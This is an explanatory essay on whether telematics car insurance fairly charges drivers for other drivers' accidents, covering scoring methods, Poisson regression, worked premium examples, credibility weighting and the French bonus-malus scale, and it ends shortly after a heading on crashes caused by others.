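# Car insurance priced from driving data: is it fair to charge a driver by other drivers' accidents?

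## How insurers price from driving data, and what the objection says

Telematics car insurance is priced partly from telematics, a recording of how the customer drives. A device, a phone app or the car itself logs each trip and sends the log to a company. The insurer or one of its suppliers then works out a driving score, which is used in setting the price. Progressive, one of the largest American insurers, began offering such a programme in 1998 and was the first big company to do so, according to *Watch Where You're Going* (Heller and DeLong, 2021), a paper for the Consumer Federation of America. Tens of millions of drivers now take part, usually in the hope of a discount. Some end up paying more without having had an accident, because other people who drove in a similar way had more accidents. The dispute is over whether that is a fair reason to charge somebody more.

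### What a premium pays for

A premium is the price of an insurance policy for a set period, commonly six months or a year. In return, the insurer covers the cost of accidents in that period, up to the policy's limits. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) is a professional body for actuaries, who calculate insurance prices. Its statement of principles, CAS (1988), lists what the price has to cover: claims, the work of settling them, commissions, taxes, administration, and a provision for profit and for costs that exceed the forecast. CAS withdrew the statement in 2020 and reinstated it in 2021 as a reference for prices under American regulation.

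Its first principle is that a rate estimates "the expected value of future costs". If a driver has a one-in-ten chance of a claim next year and the average claim costs $10,000, the expected cost is $1,000. The insurer must set the premium before the year begins, so the premium is a forecast, and the insurer uses past accidents, whether the driver's own or other people's, as evidence for it.

Third-party insurance covers the harm a driver does to others, and most developed countries make it compulsory. A driver can quickly do more damage than most people could ever pay for, and without insurance the injured person would often bear the cost. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year and close to five million are injured, according to Ben-Shahar's *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*. Every US state except New Hampshire requires drivers to have insurance. Even so, the Insurance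 Research Council estimates that 15.4% of drivers had none in 2023, up from 12.4% in 2018 (OPB, *Why car insurance costs have soared*, 2025).

Because drivers have to buy car insurance, an unfair premium matters more than an unfair price for something they could do without, such as a phone contract. A driver who thinks a premium is unfair must still pay some insurer, stop driving or break the law. Heller and DeLong conclude that governments that require people to buy car insurance have a special responsibility to keep it available and affordable.

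### How age, address and past claims came to set the price

An insurer cannot observe a person's chance of crashing, so it sorts customers by things it can observe. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) gives a simplified account of the process. The insurer defines groups that each represent a certain amount of risk. It places the customer in several of these groups, based on characteristics such as age or the weight of the car, and combines the groups' risk levels to estimate the customer's expected claims cost. A risk class is a group of customers whom the insurer treats as alike and charges the same.

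According to Heller and DeLong, American insurers have built these classes from traits including accidents and tickets, mileage, vehicle type, credit score, age, gender, marital status, postcode, occupation and education. Accidents and tickets reflect the driver's own conduct on the road. Most of the others are proxies, traits that stand in for something the insurer does not measure or is not allowed to measure. For example, youth stands in for inexperience, and an address for heavy traffic and theft.

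Actuaries do not consider it their job to prove that a trait causes accidents. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft revision of the American professional standard open for comment until May 2024, asks for a rational explanation that the link between trait and claims is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but does not require the actuary to demonstrate causation. Critics of the older factors object to this latitude, which is one reason some of them welcomed telematics. Consumer advocates, including Heller and DeLong, have hoped that driving data could remove credit scores and education from the calculation.

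### What telematics records, and for how many drivers

*Telematics in Insurance* (Qi, Woolway and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of driving data and describes the most common measurements. For speed, analysts use the average, the number of times a driver speeds, or the time spent above the local limit. They usually count harsh braking and acceleration events, which the device logs when the change in speed crosses a threshold. Sideways force shows how sharply a driver takes corners. Distance and time of day measure exposure, since more miles and more night driving generally bring more risk. A phone can also detect when it is being handled, because it moves differently in the hand than when fixed to the dashboard.

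A record of harsh braking does not include the reason for it. The log of a driver who brakes hard because a child has run into the road can look the same as the log of one who was following too closely, unless the analyst adds information about traffic, weather or the road. Only a few of the studies that Qi and colleagues reviewed took such context into account.

Companies record more data than they say they use. Heller and DeLong collected the public descriptions of the large American programmes as of 2021 and noted that neither Progressive nor GEICO had published a full list of the data it gathers.

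| Insurer and programme | What the company said it measures |
|---|---|
| Progressive, Snapshot | Time of day, sudden changes in speed, miles driven, distracted driving |
| Allstate, Drivewise | Speed, braking and time of day for the price; other data collected as well |
| State Farm, Drive Safe and Save | Acceleration, braking, speed, sharp turns, phone use, time of day |
| GEICO, DriveEasy | Handheld calls and other phone use, miles driven, hard braking, time of day |

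Other programmes also log location, type of road, lane changes and left turns. Some insurers charge mainly by distance (pay-as-you-drive). Others also price driving style (pay-how-you-drive), and this second kind provokes most of the argument about other people's accidents.

Early programmes recorded driving with a "black box" fitted in the car or a unit plugged into its diagnostic port. Most of the largest American telematics insurers have now added phone apps or replaced the plug-in units with them. Apps are cheaper, but Qi and colleagues point out that they exclude people without a modern smartphone, many of them elderly. The newest systems calculate the driver's score on the phone. Carscoops' *Your Insurer’s App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* (2026) describes one from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and its partner IMS, which sends the insurer a score and some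 related attributes but keeps the raw driving data on the phone. Neither company had named an insurer using it by September 2026. Carscoops also notes that an unlocked screen does not show that the phone's owner was texting, or even driving. Cars can also record driving data without an added device, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors of selling such data from millions of vehicles without proper consent.

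Estimates of how many people are covered vary considerably by source and method. Berg Insight's *Insurance Telematics in Europe and North America* estimates that European insurers had 13.8 million telematics policies in force at the end of 2024. Research and Markets' *Europe and North America Insurance Telematics Report 2025-2029* (2026), a press release for the same study, puts 10.0 million of those in Italy, 1.5 million in Germany and 1.3 million in the United Kingdom. North America had 20.2 million. PTOLEMUS Consulting Group's *60 Million Drivers Now Insured Through Telematics, PTOLEMUS Finds* (2025) reports more than 60 million customers worldwide, in 59 countries. PTOLEMUS advises insurers on setting up these programmes, so it has an interest in the market growing.

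Surveys of American drivers suggest that a larger share have policies priced from driving data than the policy counts do. JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) reports that 20% of customers have such a policy, as do 30% of recent shoppers and 34% of those buying from a new insurer. A survey by LendingTree, a loan-comparison company, found 26% of drivers enrolled, and 40% of Gen Z drivers. But North America has 20.2 million of these policies for some 311 million cars and light trucks, or about one for every fifteen vehicles. Part of the gap must come from policies that cover several cars. Part may come from JD Power's sample, since all 12,437 people in it had asked a rival insurer for a quote in the previous six months. A regulator who needs a figure for one state would do better to ask that state's insurers.

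Enrolment is normally voluntary, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that a monitored policy is the only kind many young British drivers can afford. California is the American exception, and a bill described in CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance rates* (2026) would change the law there.

### A driver who has never crashed

Ruth is an invented driver in an ordinary situation. She has had a licence for fifteen years and has never had a crash, a claim or a ticket. She lets her insurer's phone app monitor her driving because the advertisement promised savings. Her drive to work crosses a busy city centre, and she brakes hard more often than most of the insurer's customers. At renewal her premium goes up from $1,000 to $1,200, even though she still hasn't had a crash, because the insurer has found that customers who brake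 as she does make more claims.

Leaving out expenses and profit, the insurer might calculate Ruth's increase as follows. It has 1,000 customers, and an average claim costs it $10,000. In a year, the 800 customers who brake gently make 76 claims, a claim rate of 9.5 per hundred drivers. The 200 who brake like Ruth make 24 claims, or 12 per hundred. If everyone paid the same amount, this pooled price would be $1,000. If the insurer splits the customers into two risk classes, the gentle brakers pay $950 each and the drivers in Ruth's class pay $1,200 each. At least 176 of the 200 people in her class will make no claim that year, but the insurer charges them the same as the rest because it cannot tell in advance which ones they are.

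Progressive has said that 20% of Snapshot users see their rate go up, a figure that Heller and DeLong take from a 2020 review of the programme. One study in the review by Qi and colleagues found that harsh braking, night driving and large changes of speed strongly predicted how often drivers claim. Angelica Solutions Services, a company that gave written evidence to the UK Parliament, reported a tenfold difference in claim frequency between the highest- and lowest-scoring monitored drivers. That figure compares the two ends of the scale and comes from a company arguing for the benefits of telematics, so it is weak evidence about a driver like Ruth, who is somewhat worse than average on one measure.

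### The objection in three versions

Ruth is likely to say that she is paying for what other people did. This complaint can mean at least three things, and a price that resolves it in one sense may not resolve it in another.

The most literal version of the objection, the one from others' conduct, is that other people's accidents are no reason to charge a driver more. Ruth did not cause those 24 claims and had no say over the people who did. She objects to the type of reason, so a more accurate score would not satisfy her. The same complaint applies to a surcharge for age or address, which also rests on what other people of that age or in that district have done.

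In the version of the objection based on the driver's own record, Ruth demands to be judged by what she has done, meaning her fifteen years without a crash, a claim or a ticket. She wants own-record pricing, in which the insurer sets the premium from the driver's past claims, crashes and traffic offences. A driver with two recent crashes could not use this version to avoid a higher price, and Ruth would not want him to. She might concede that braking is also something she has done, but still maintain that braking hard without hitting anyone should not count against her.

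The control version of the objection is that drivers should be able to avoid the higher price by their own choices. It allows insurers to use other people's accidents if the customer could reasonably change the trait being measured. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius treat a customer's lack of influence over the premium as one possible sign of unfair pricing. Their example is some Dutch car insurers that charged certain customers more for having a letter in their house number, such as 11B, which nobody could change without moving house. They expect driving data to do much better by this test, since people can control how they drive. Ruth may agree that she can control her speed but still think she can't choose the city-centre traffic on her way to work.

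The three versions of the objection don't always apply to the same prices. All three apply to charging a nineteen-year-old more for being nineteen. The first two also apply to a price per mile with a rate based on everyone's claims, but the third doesn't apply to a driver who is able to lower that price by driving less.

Insurers answer with actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer should pay the expected cost of his or her own claims. They would say that Ruth's fifteen years without a crash count in her favour, but that crashes are rare enough that many riskier drivers could have the same record. For such cases the CAS statement allows actuaries to use "the aggregate experience of similar risks", and it treats the result as an estimate of the cost of insuring each individual in the class. On this account, the $1,200 is a forecast of Ruth's own costs based on other people's accidents.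 If the insurer returned to charging everybody $1,000, the 800 gentle brakers would each pay $50 above their expected cost so that Ruth and the 199 others could each pay $200 below theirs. Insurers regard this cross-subsidy as the real case of paying for somebody else. Ben-Shahar, who favours telematics, adds that hard braking and speeding help to cause accidents, whereas marital status and credit scores only correlate with them.

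## Finding out whose accidents set a driver's price

Insurers call Ruth's $1,200 premium a forecast of her own costs, while she calls it a bill for other people's crashes. Both mean the same calculation, which turns the trips recorded on her phone into the price on her renewal notice. Other people's accidents enter that calculation at a particular step, which a regulator can ask the insurer to show.

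### Counting what the driver does

Insurers rarely price from the raw log of a trip. *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2017) analyses a Belgian programme for young drivers. A box in the car sent its log to a data company, which sent the insurer daily totals of the number of trips and the distance covered, split by type of road and time of day.

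To count events such as hard braking, an insurer must also decide what qualifies. Tesla sells car insurance in several American states and publishes its scoring rules, which most insurers do not. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines hard braking, for version 2.2 of the score, as losing more than 6.7 mph in one second. The score uses the time a driver spends braking that hard as a percentage of all time spent braking more than a third as hard, capped at 5.2%. In cars with a newer computer, braking for a yellow light is left out if the cameras detected the light.

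Another company could set these thresholds differently and classify different people as hard brakers. The 2023 paper *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* notes that analysts could build countless measures from the same log, and that choosing among them relies heavily on human judgement. Still, everything up to this point describes the customer's own driving.

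### Turning counts into weights

An insurer can't price a count of hard stops until it knows how often drivers with similar counts make claims, so it matches each customer's driving record with that customer's policy and claims. Most of the matched records show no claim. In *The added value of dynamically updating motor insurance prices*, Henckaerts and Antonio studied a Belgian insurer with about 400,000 policyholders a year, and 95.6% of the records they used to build their prices had no claim. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing from one person's history about whether hard braking predicts claims, and needs thousands of histories.

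The usual tool is Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events. It estimates a driver's expected number of claims as

E[N] = e × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ)

- N is the number of claims the driver makes in the period, and E[N] is its expected value, the average over many drivers with the same measurements.
- e is the exposure, the fraction of a year for which the driver has cover. Six months' cover halves the expected number.
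- x₁ to xₚ are the measurements, such as hard stops per 100 km or the share of driving done at night.
- β₀ sets the starting point: exp(β₀) is the yearly claim rate of a driver whose measurements are all zero.
- β₁ to βₚ are the weights. One more unit of x₁ multiplies the expected number of claims by exp(β₁).

"Poisson" refers to the assumption that a driver with λ expected claims has exactly n claims with probability exp(−λ)λⁿ/n!. The analyst's software picks the values of β that make the claims in the data most probable. The predicted claims for all the customers in the data then add up to the number of claims those customers made, which Henckaerts and Antonio call the balance property. If the measurements only sort people into classes, the same is true within each class, so a class's fitted claim rate is its claims divided by its driver-years.

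Other people's accidents enter the price at this step. The weights summarize which customers in the data made claims, and any one customer is a tiny part of that data.

Some weights come from crashes detected by sensors rather than from claims. For *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, Cevolini and Esposito (2022) interviewed executives, an actuary and data specialists at Italian insurers and international software suppliers. Insurers told them that they start from claims in which the customer was at fault. One supplier instead identified crashes from its own sensor data and looked at the driving just before them, using 91 days of monitoring to predict crashes in the next 90. The two methods can give different results because drivers do not claim for every crash. Some pay for small damage themselves to keep a no-claims discount.

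Tesla's formula multiplies factors in the same way. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, version 3.0 starts from 0.328 predicted collisions per million miles and multiplies that by 1.259 for each percentage point of hard braking, with other multipliers for sharp turns, close following, speeding and late-night driving. Tesla fitted the starting rate and multipliers to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving by its fleet. It converts the predicted collision rate to a score out of 100. A driver with no counted events gets 100, and one with 2% hard braking and no other counted events gets 89.

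Refitting the formula can change a score without any change in the driving. If a car's driver-assistance system shuts itself off once in a day because the driver ignored its warnings, and nothing else goes wrong, that day scores 92.8 under version 2.2 of Tesla's formula and 96.6 under version 3.0. Tesla also changed which miles it measures against, which may account for part of the difference.

### A worked example with 10,000 drivers

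Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and sorts them by hard braking. An average claim costs $10,000, and the example leaves out expenses and profit.

| Class | Drivers | Claims in the year | Claim rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely brake hard | 5,000 | 150 | 3% | $300 |
| In the middle | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | $500 |
| Often brake hard | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | $1,000 |
| Everybody, at a pooled price | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | $500 |

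In the regression, exp(β₀) is 0.03, the claim rate of the gentlest class. The weight for the middle class is 0.51, which multiplies that rate by 1.67, and the weight for frequent hard braking is 1.20, which multiplies it by 3.33.

Omar, an invented new customer, often brakes hard, so the insurer charges him 0.03 × 3.33 × $10,000, or about $1,000. None of the 200 claims behind that price is his, since he was insured elsewhere. Even if he had been one of the 2,000 drivers, a year without a claim would have lowered the class price by only about 50 cents, and a year with one claim would have raised it by about $4.50. An insurer can give Omar's own record more influence by adding a credibility weight, which is the share of the estimate based on that record, but the braking formula does not include one.

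If next year resembles the last, about nine in ten of the drivers in Omar's class will make no claim. Each of them will still have paid $700 more than a gentle braker. As with Ruth's class, the insurer cannot pick them out beforehand, and the braking data help less with this than the prices suggest. Barry and Charpentier (2022) set out the arithmetic in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*:

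Var[Y] = Var(E[Y|Θ]) + E(Var[Y|Θ])

Y is a driver's loss and Θ is that driver's true risk, which nobody knows exactly. Var(E[Y|Θ]) is the variance between drivers of different risk, which customers bear by paying different premiums. E[Var(Y|Θ)] is the variance due to luck among drivers of equal risk, which the insurer bears. If Y is the number of claims and the three braking classes stand in for Θ, the variance is 0.0007 between classes and 0.05 within them. The classes therefore explain about 1.4% of the variance in claim counts, even though one class pays more than three times as much as another.

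Omar's premium also pays for accidents, but not the ones that set his price. The 2,000 drivers in his class pay a total of $2 million, enough to cover the 200 claims the insurer expects next year. If Omar crashes, the insurer pays out perhaps ten times his premium. If he doesn't, his $1,000 goes to people who did. If the class makes 230 claims, the insurer must cover the extra $300,000 from other customers' premiums or its own capital. Cevolini and Esposito therefore write that people who pay premiums are not paying for themselves, and this applies to a gentle braker who pays $300 as well as to Omar.

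A complaint about "other people's accidents" may be about last year's claims, which set the weights, or next year's, which the premiums pay for. Every insurance customer helps pay for next year's claims, including customers with a pooled price. Only last year's claims explain why Omar pays $1,000 and somebody else pays $300, and only in combination with his own braking.

### Joining the score to the older factors

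An insurer would rarely set a whole premium from hard braking alone. The professionals Cevolini and Esposito interviewed described pricing in two stages. The insurer first uses conventional factors, such as age, car, address and past claims, to estimate a claim rate for each group of customers. For example, it might expect 10% of 40-year-old Milanese men with a Fiat Panda and a clean record to claim next year.

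The insurer then adds a behavioural score, which typically places the driver in a low, moderate or high band. The interviewees said this helps explain why some members of a group do better than its average and others worse. During the interviews, in 2020 and 2021, Italian companies were moving from a simple discount at renewal towards building driving data into the price.

Henckaerts and Antonio put the same structure into a formula:

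π*(x, z) = π(x) × δ(z)

Here π(x) is the baseline price from the conventional factors x, δ(z) is an adjustment from the telematics data z, and π* is the final price. The baseline was estimated on the insurer's whole portfolio, and the adjustment only on drivers who had taken a telematics box, which the insurer offered to people under 26. Postcode had the most influence on predicted claim frequency in the baseline, with about 35% of the total, followed by years of driving experience with 14%.

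The researchers tested many telematics measures for the adjustment and kept four: yearly distance, hard braking, sudden sideways movement and the share of driving at night. None of the measures did much to help predict the cost of a claim, so the adjustment changed only the expected number of claims. A driver with average mileage and no risky events got a discount of around 50%. An average amount of hard braking then added roughly 35%, sideways movement 20% and night driving 10%. Total adjustments ranged from a discount of about 95% to a penalty of more than 300%, and around 60% of drivers got a discount. The researchers only calculated these adjustments, and the insurer did not apply them to the prices it charged.

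A driver's final price therefore depends on the accidents of at least two groups of other people. One group has a similar age, car and postcode, and the other has similar driving records. The driver's own past claims can also affect the price through a no-claims discount.

### Is the price based on individual characteristics?

Companies and researchers often describe telematics insurance as personal. Tesla tells customers that the premium is "determined by actual driving behaviors", although the same page lists the car's model and the address where the customer keeps it as factors in the price. Tesla also assumes a score of 90 for new customers, so their first premium does not reflect their driving. Qi and colleagues call such insurance "more personalised", and *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) refers to "directly measuring how a vehicle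 is operated".

One way to test these descriptions is to change other people's claims while keeping Omar's driving the same. If the 2,000 frequent hard brakers had made 160 claims instead of 200, his price would be $800. If their claims stay the same but Omar learns to brake gently, his price falls to $300. The description is right that his behaviour matters, but it omits that other people's accidents determine how much it matters.

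Cevolini and Esposito similarly write that telematics premiums are not customised, if that means calculated entirely from a person's own data. They are customised in a looser sense, since people in the same conventional group can now pay different amounts for driving differently. Barry and Charpentier add that actuaries have hardly changed their methods, while the idea of a fair premium has shifted towards the individual. A regulator could reasonably object to an advertisement that promises a price based only on the customer's own driving. "Based partly on how you drive, compared with other drivers' claims" would be accurate.

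### How much driving data improves the forecast

If other people's accidents set Omar's price, comparing him with those people should at least predict claims better than age and postcode do. Several studies have tested this, and their results agree on the direction.

Verbelen and colleagues used records of young Belgian drivers who drove more than 297 million km between 2010 and 2014. They compared three models, one with conventional factors, one with telematics data and one with both. They fitted each model on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The conventional model had an average prediction error of 0.1790 on a standard logarithmic score, where lower is better. Telematics data alone gave 0.1787, hardly an improvement, and the combination gave 0.1764. The telematics data included distance, road type and time of day, but not braking or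 cornering.

Henckaerts and Antonio did have braking data, and they used a harder test. They fitted their adjustment to driving in 2017 and 2018, then tested it on 10,481 policyholders in 2019. The adjustment reduced error by 1.5%, measured by Poisson deviance, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the claims that occurred. It also raised the Gini index from 0.136 to 0.207. This index is zero if claims are spread evenly across drivers ranked by predicted risk, and rises as claims are concentrated among the drivers ranked riskiest.

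An improvement of 1.5% is larger than it sounds, because claims are rare and mostly down to luck, so even a good score cannot reduce the error by much. In the 10,000-driver example, moving from the pooled price to the three class prices cuts the deviance by only about 4%. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cautions against treating such figures as financial gains, since adequate premiums and profit depend on claim sizes, expenses and competition as well as claim counts.

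The results for single measures matter more to someone like Ruth. On the years used for fitting, mileage alone improved the deviance by 0.91% and hard braking alone by 0.85%. On the following year, mileage still improved it by 0.88%, but hard braking improved it by only 0.29%. So the evidence for charging by distance held up in this portfolio, but the evidence for charging by braking became much weaker.

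Two other papers had similar findings. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) reports, from a major European insurer, that telematics data alone beat conventional factors alone and that the two together did best. But some of the insurer's conventional factors were missing or unreliable, which favors telematics in the comparison. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) found that a full set of 49 variables did better than the ten conventional ones alone. Its five most useful telematics measures, including distance and the share of trips on Tuesdays, ranked above the number of years without a claim.

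These gains may be somewhat overstated. The two Belgian studies and *Data Mining of Telematics Data* matched claims with driving from the same period, but an insurer that sets a price in advance has to assume that people will keep driving as they did. A crash may also add a hard-braking event to the driver's log. Most of the studies that Qi and colleagues reviewed had fewer than about 3,000 drivers, and none was as large as a big insurer's portfolio.

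Many papers also use the same data. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, and *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) both use an artificial portfolio of 100,000 records modelled on a Canadian insurer's customers, so agreement between such papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Boucher and Pigeon found that telematics greatly reduced the need for credit score, home territory, age, sex and marital status in the artificial data. When they checked their results against the insurer's real records, the reduction for credit score and territory was much smaller.

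The drivers in the data may not resemble the drivers whose prices are based on it. Only 10% to 15% of the Canadian insurer's customers had chosen telematics, and Boucher and Pigeon report that an unusually high share of them were risky drivers looking for a discount. About 42% of the young Belgians had a telematics box, and Henckaerts and Antonio found no significant difference in claims between those with a box and those without.

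The evidence supports using driving data alongside conventional factors, and distance driven is the best supported measure. It does not show that a particular insurer's surcharge is the right size, because that depends on the insurer's claims data.

### What to ask an insurer for

Tesla's pages show that a company can publish its event definitions and weights and stay in business. A regulator or advocate examining a driving-data price could ask for:

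- A list of everything the device, app or car records, and which items affect the price. For each item, the threshold, any cap and the exceptions, such as braking for a yellow light.
- The source of the weights: how many drivers, over which years and in which places, and whether the outcome was at-fault claims, all claims or crashes that a sensor detected. If a supplier built the score, whose customers it used.
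- How those drivers came to be in the data, and how they differ from the customers who will pay the price.
- The number of claims behind each class. With 200 claims among 2,000 drivers, chance alone could put the right price for Omar's class anywhere from about $860 to $1,140. With 20 claims among 200 drivers the range would be roughly $560 to $1,440.
- Predicted and actual claims for each band of scores, in a year that the analyst did not use to fit the model. This works even where the model is too complicated for anyone to read its weights.
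- The improvement over the insurer's existing factors, for the same customers, with driving recorded before the claims it is supposed to predict. The figure for each measure separately, since a strong result for mileage can hide a weak one for braking.
- The formula that joins the score to the older factors, the largest possible discount and surcharge, and the share of customers whose price goes up.
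- What changed the last time the insurer or supplier refitted the score, and how many customers' prices moved although their driving had not.
- For an individual customer, the class or score, the predicted claim rate and the uncertainty around it. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) gives an example from the artificial Canadian portfolio: a driver with a predicted claim rate of 22% had an upper bound, at 80% confidence, of 39%.
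- The changes that would lower that customer's price. For the same driver, one suggestion included giving up rush-hour driving entirely, so it is also worth asking whether the customer could realistically do it.

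## Comparing it with a price based only on the driver's own record

If Ruth objects to paying for other people's accidents, the obvious alternative is to base her price only on her own record. This looks attractive to her because she has had no accidents in fifteen years. Insurers already use past claims to set premiums, but normally together with other factors. How they use claims, and why they don't rely on them alone, is a good test of her idea.

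### How the French scale works

Many insurers lower the price after each year without a claim. The British call this a no-claims discount. A bonus-malus system also raises the price after a claim. According to *Loss Data Analytics*, an actuarial textbook, such systems are meant to encourage careful driving and to make people pay in proportion to the risk their claims suggest.

In France, every insurer must use the same legal scale to adjust premiums for a driver's own claims. According to Service-Public's official guide, *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*, the insurer multiplies a reference premium by the driver's coefficient, which starts at 1. Each year without an at-fault claim multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each at-fault claim multiplies it by 1.25, or by 1.125 if the driver was only partly responsible. The coefficient stays between 0.50 and 3.50, and drivers keep it when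 they change insurer.

Two drivers each have a reference premium of €1,000. One never causes an accident, and the other causes only one, in the fourth year.

| After this many years | No accident | One accident in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 3 | €850 | €850 |
| 4 | €800 | €1,060 |
| 6 | €720 | €950 |
| 10 | €570 | €760 |
| 13 | €500 | €640 |
| 18 | €500 | €500 |

The accident adds about €2,260 to the second driver's premiums over fourteen years. The insurer may have paid out far more than that.

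The scale doesn't separate ordinary drivers very well. Going by the two multipliers alone, a driver who causes an accident about once every five years stays at roughly the same point on the scale, and one who does so less often gradually moves down to 0.50. A driver with a 2% chance of an accident each year and one with an 8% chance will probably both end up at 0.50. If most customers pay half the reference premium, the insurer has to set that premium high enough for half of it to cover the claims.

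Insurers set the reference premium freely. The standard clause, translated in French Business Law's *Article Annexe à l’article A121-1 of the French Insurance Code*, bases it on the vehicle, the area, the type of use and possibly the mileage. Service-Public's *Car insurance* adds that insurers use statistics on the number and cost of accidents. A French driver's own record therefore adjusts a price already based on other drivers' accidents.

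### How much a record is worth

Suppose the drivers in an invented population average 0.05 claims a year, or one claim in twenty years of driving, and a claim costs $10,000. Leaving out expenses and profit, the pooled price is $500. Some of these drivers are riskier than others, and a driver's past claims give some evidence of which ones. Actuaries combine the two sources of information like this:

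estimated claim rate = Z × (driver's own claims per year) + (1 − Z) × (group's claims per year)

Z is the credibility weight. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the formula for it, which follows from four steps:

1. Each driver has a true claim rate, λ, which nobody can observe. Its average across drivers is m, here 0.05, and its variance across drivers is v.
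2. Over n years the driver makes X claims a year on average. X differs from λ through luck. If claims follow the Poisson distribution, the variance due to luck is λ for one year, which averages m across drivers. Over n years it averages m/n.
3. The estimate misses the true rate by Z(X − λ) + (1 − Z)(m − λ). The two parts are unrelated, so the average squared miss is Z²m/n + (1 − Z)²v.
4. The best Z makes that as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Zm/n = (1 − Z)v, and therefore Z = n/(n + k), where k = m/v.

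So k is the number of years at which the driver's record and the group count equally. It is larger when luck explains more of the variation in accident records and differences between drivers explain less. This example uses k = 20, which makes v equal to 0.0025. The standard deviation of drivers' true rates is then 0.05, the same as the average rate.

| Years of record | Weight on own record | Record alone, one claim | Blended, no claims | Blended, one claim |
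|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $10,000 | $476 | $952 |
| 3 | 13% | $3,333 | $435 | $870 |
| 10 | 33% | $1,000 | $333 | $667 |
| 20 | 50% | $500 | $250 | $500 |

A price based only on the driver's own record is $0 for a driver with no claims, however many years the record covers. The blended price after three clean years is $435, only $65 below the pooled price, and a driver would need twenty clean years to bring it down to half the pooled price. One claim in the first year nearly doubles the price. A claim is much stronger evidence about a driver's risk than a clean year, because most drivers, risky or not, have no claims in a given year.

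The value of k is an assumption, but it can be checked against an old measurement. In *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*, Bailey and Simon used 1957 and 1958 claims from almost every insurer in Canada to compare drivers with clean records to the average for their class. Drivers with at least one clean year made 4% to 7% fewer claims, depending on the class, which fits the 5% in the table. Drivers with at least three clean years made 6% to 10% fewer, less than the 13% the formula gives.

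Part of the shortfall comes from drivers joining and leaving the classes. Bailey and Simon thought this could explain all of it only if people's chances of an accident also changed over time, or if a small number of drivers were much more accident-prone than the rest. If people do change, a clean year from long ago predicts next year less well than a recent one, and the formula gives too much credit for a long record. Their data are nearly seventy years old and from one country, so I would not apply the percentages to a modern insurer. An insurer can repeat the calculation on its own claims, though, and a regulator can ask for the result.

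### If the record set the whole price

Pure own-record pricing would set Z at 1. In the invented population, if drivers' true rates follow the textbook's gamma distribution, 87% of drivers have no claims in three years and would pay nothing, so the other 13% would pay for everybody. Premiums would still average $500 a driver, but individual premiums would be far from expected costs. Drivers with one claim in three years would pay $3,333, although they will cost the insurer an average of $870 in the following year.

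A driver who pays $3,333 a year for the three years that a $10,000 claim stays on the record has repaid the full cost of the claim, so the insurer has in effect only lent them the money. People buy insurance to avoid bearing the whole cost of a crash, and a price based only on their own record would make them bear it.

Many of the people paying nothing would also be dangerous. A driver with four times the average risk, or 0.2 claims a year, has a 55% chance of going three years without a claim. Open Actuarial Textbooks also describes an older rule that gives a record full weight once it is large enough for the number of claims to be within 5% of the expected number 95% of the time. That takes about 1,537 claims, and an average driver, who makes 0.05 a year, would need more than 30,000 years to make that many.

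New drivers have no record, so Z is zero and their price has to be based on other drivers. In France, insurers may charge them extra for having no record. Service-Public's *Car insurance: young driver and premium* gives the maximum surcharge as 100% of the premium in the first year, 50% in the second if the driver has caused no accident, and nothing in the third. With a reference premium of €500, a new driver could pay €1,000, then €712.50, then €450. People who learned through the accompanied-driving scheme pay at most half the surcharge. The rule depends on insurance history, not age, so it also covers a 50-year-old who has had no car insurance for three years.

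The blended price also depends on other people's claims. Both the average of 0.05 and k come from those claims, since an insurer can only find out how much drivers differ by looking at many of them. Two drivers with identical records would pay different prices if their insurers' other customers had different accident rates.

### What Ruth's fifteen years should count for

An insurer can apply a credibility weight within a class built from driving data. Ruth's class makes 12 claims a year per hundred drivers, which gave her a price of $1,200. Suppose drivers in the class differ as much, relative to their average, as those in the invented population. Then k is 1/0.12, or about 8, and her fifteen clean years get 64% of the weight. Her price falls to about $430. A gentle braker with the same record would go from $950 to about $390. Ruth would still pay more because of how she brakes, but the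 difference would fall from $250 to less than $40.

That result depends heavily on the assumption. If drivers in her class differed only half as much, k would be 33 and her price would be about $830. Bailey and Simon concluded that a driver's own claims add little accuracy where the classes are already narrow and reflect real differences in risk. The better the driving score sorts people by risk, the less Ruth's record should count. An insurer that ignores fifteen clean years is in effect claiming that its score leaves almost no differences in risk within a class, and it ought to be able to show that from its data.

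The opposite mistake is to charge twice for the same risk. Actuaries know this problem from bonus-malus systems, and *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System* (2019) proposes a way around it. Frequent hard brakers pay more because the insurer expects more claims from them as a class. If one of them then has a claim and pays the same percentage surcharge as everybody else, the insurer has counted part of the risk twice. Under the assumptions above, one claim in three years should raise the price by 54% in a class with 0.10 claims a year but by 83% in a class with 0.03, so a uniform surcharge can't be right for both.

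### Crashes that somebody else caused

A driver's own record also reflects other people's conduct. A driver who is hit from behind while stopped at a red light can pay more at renewal.

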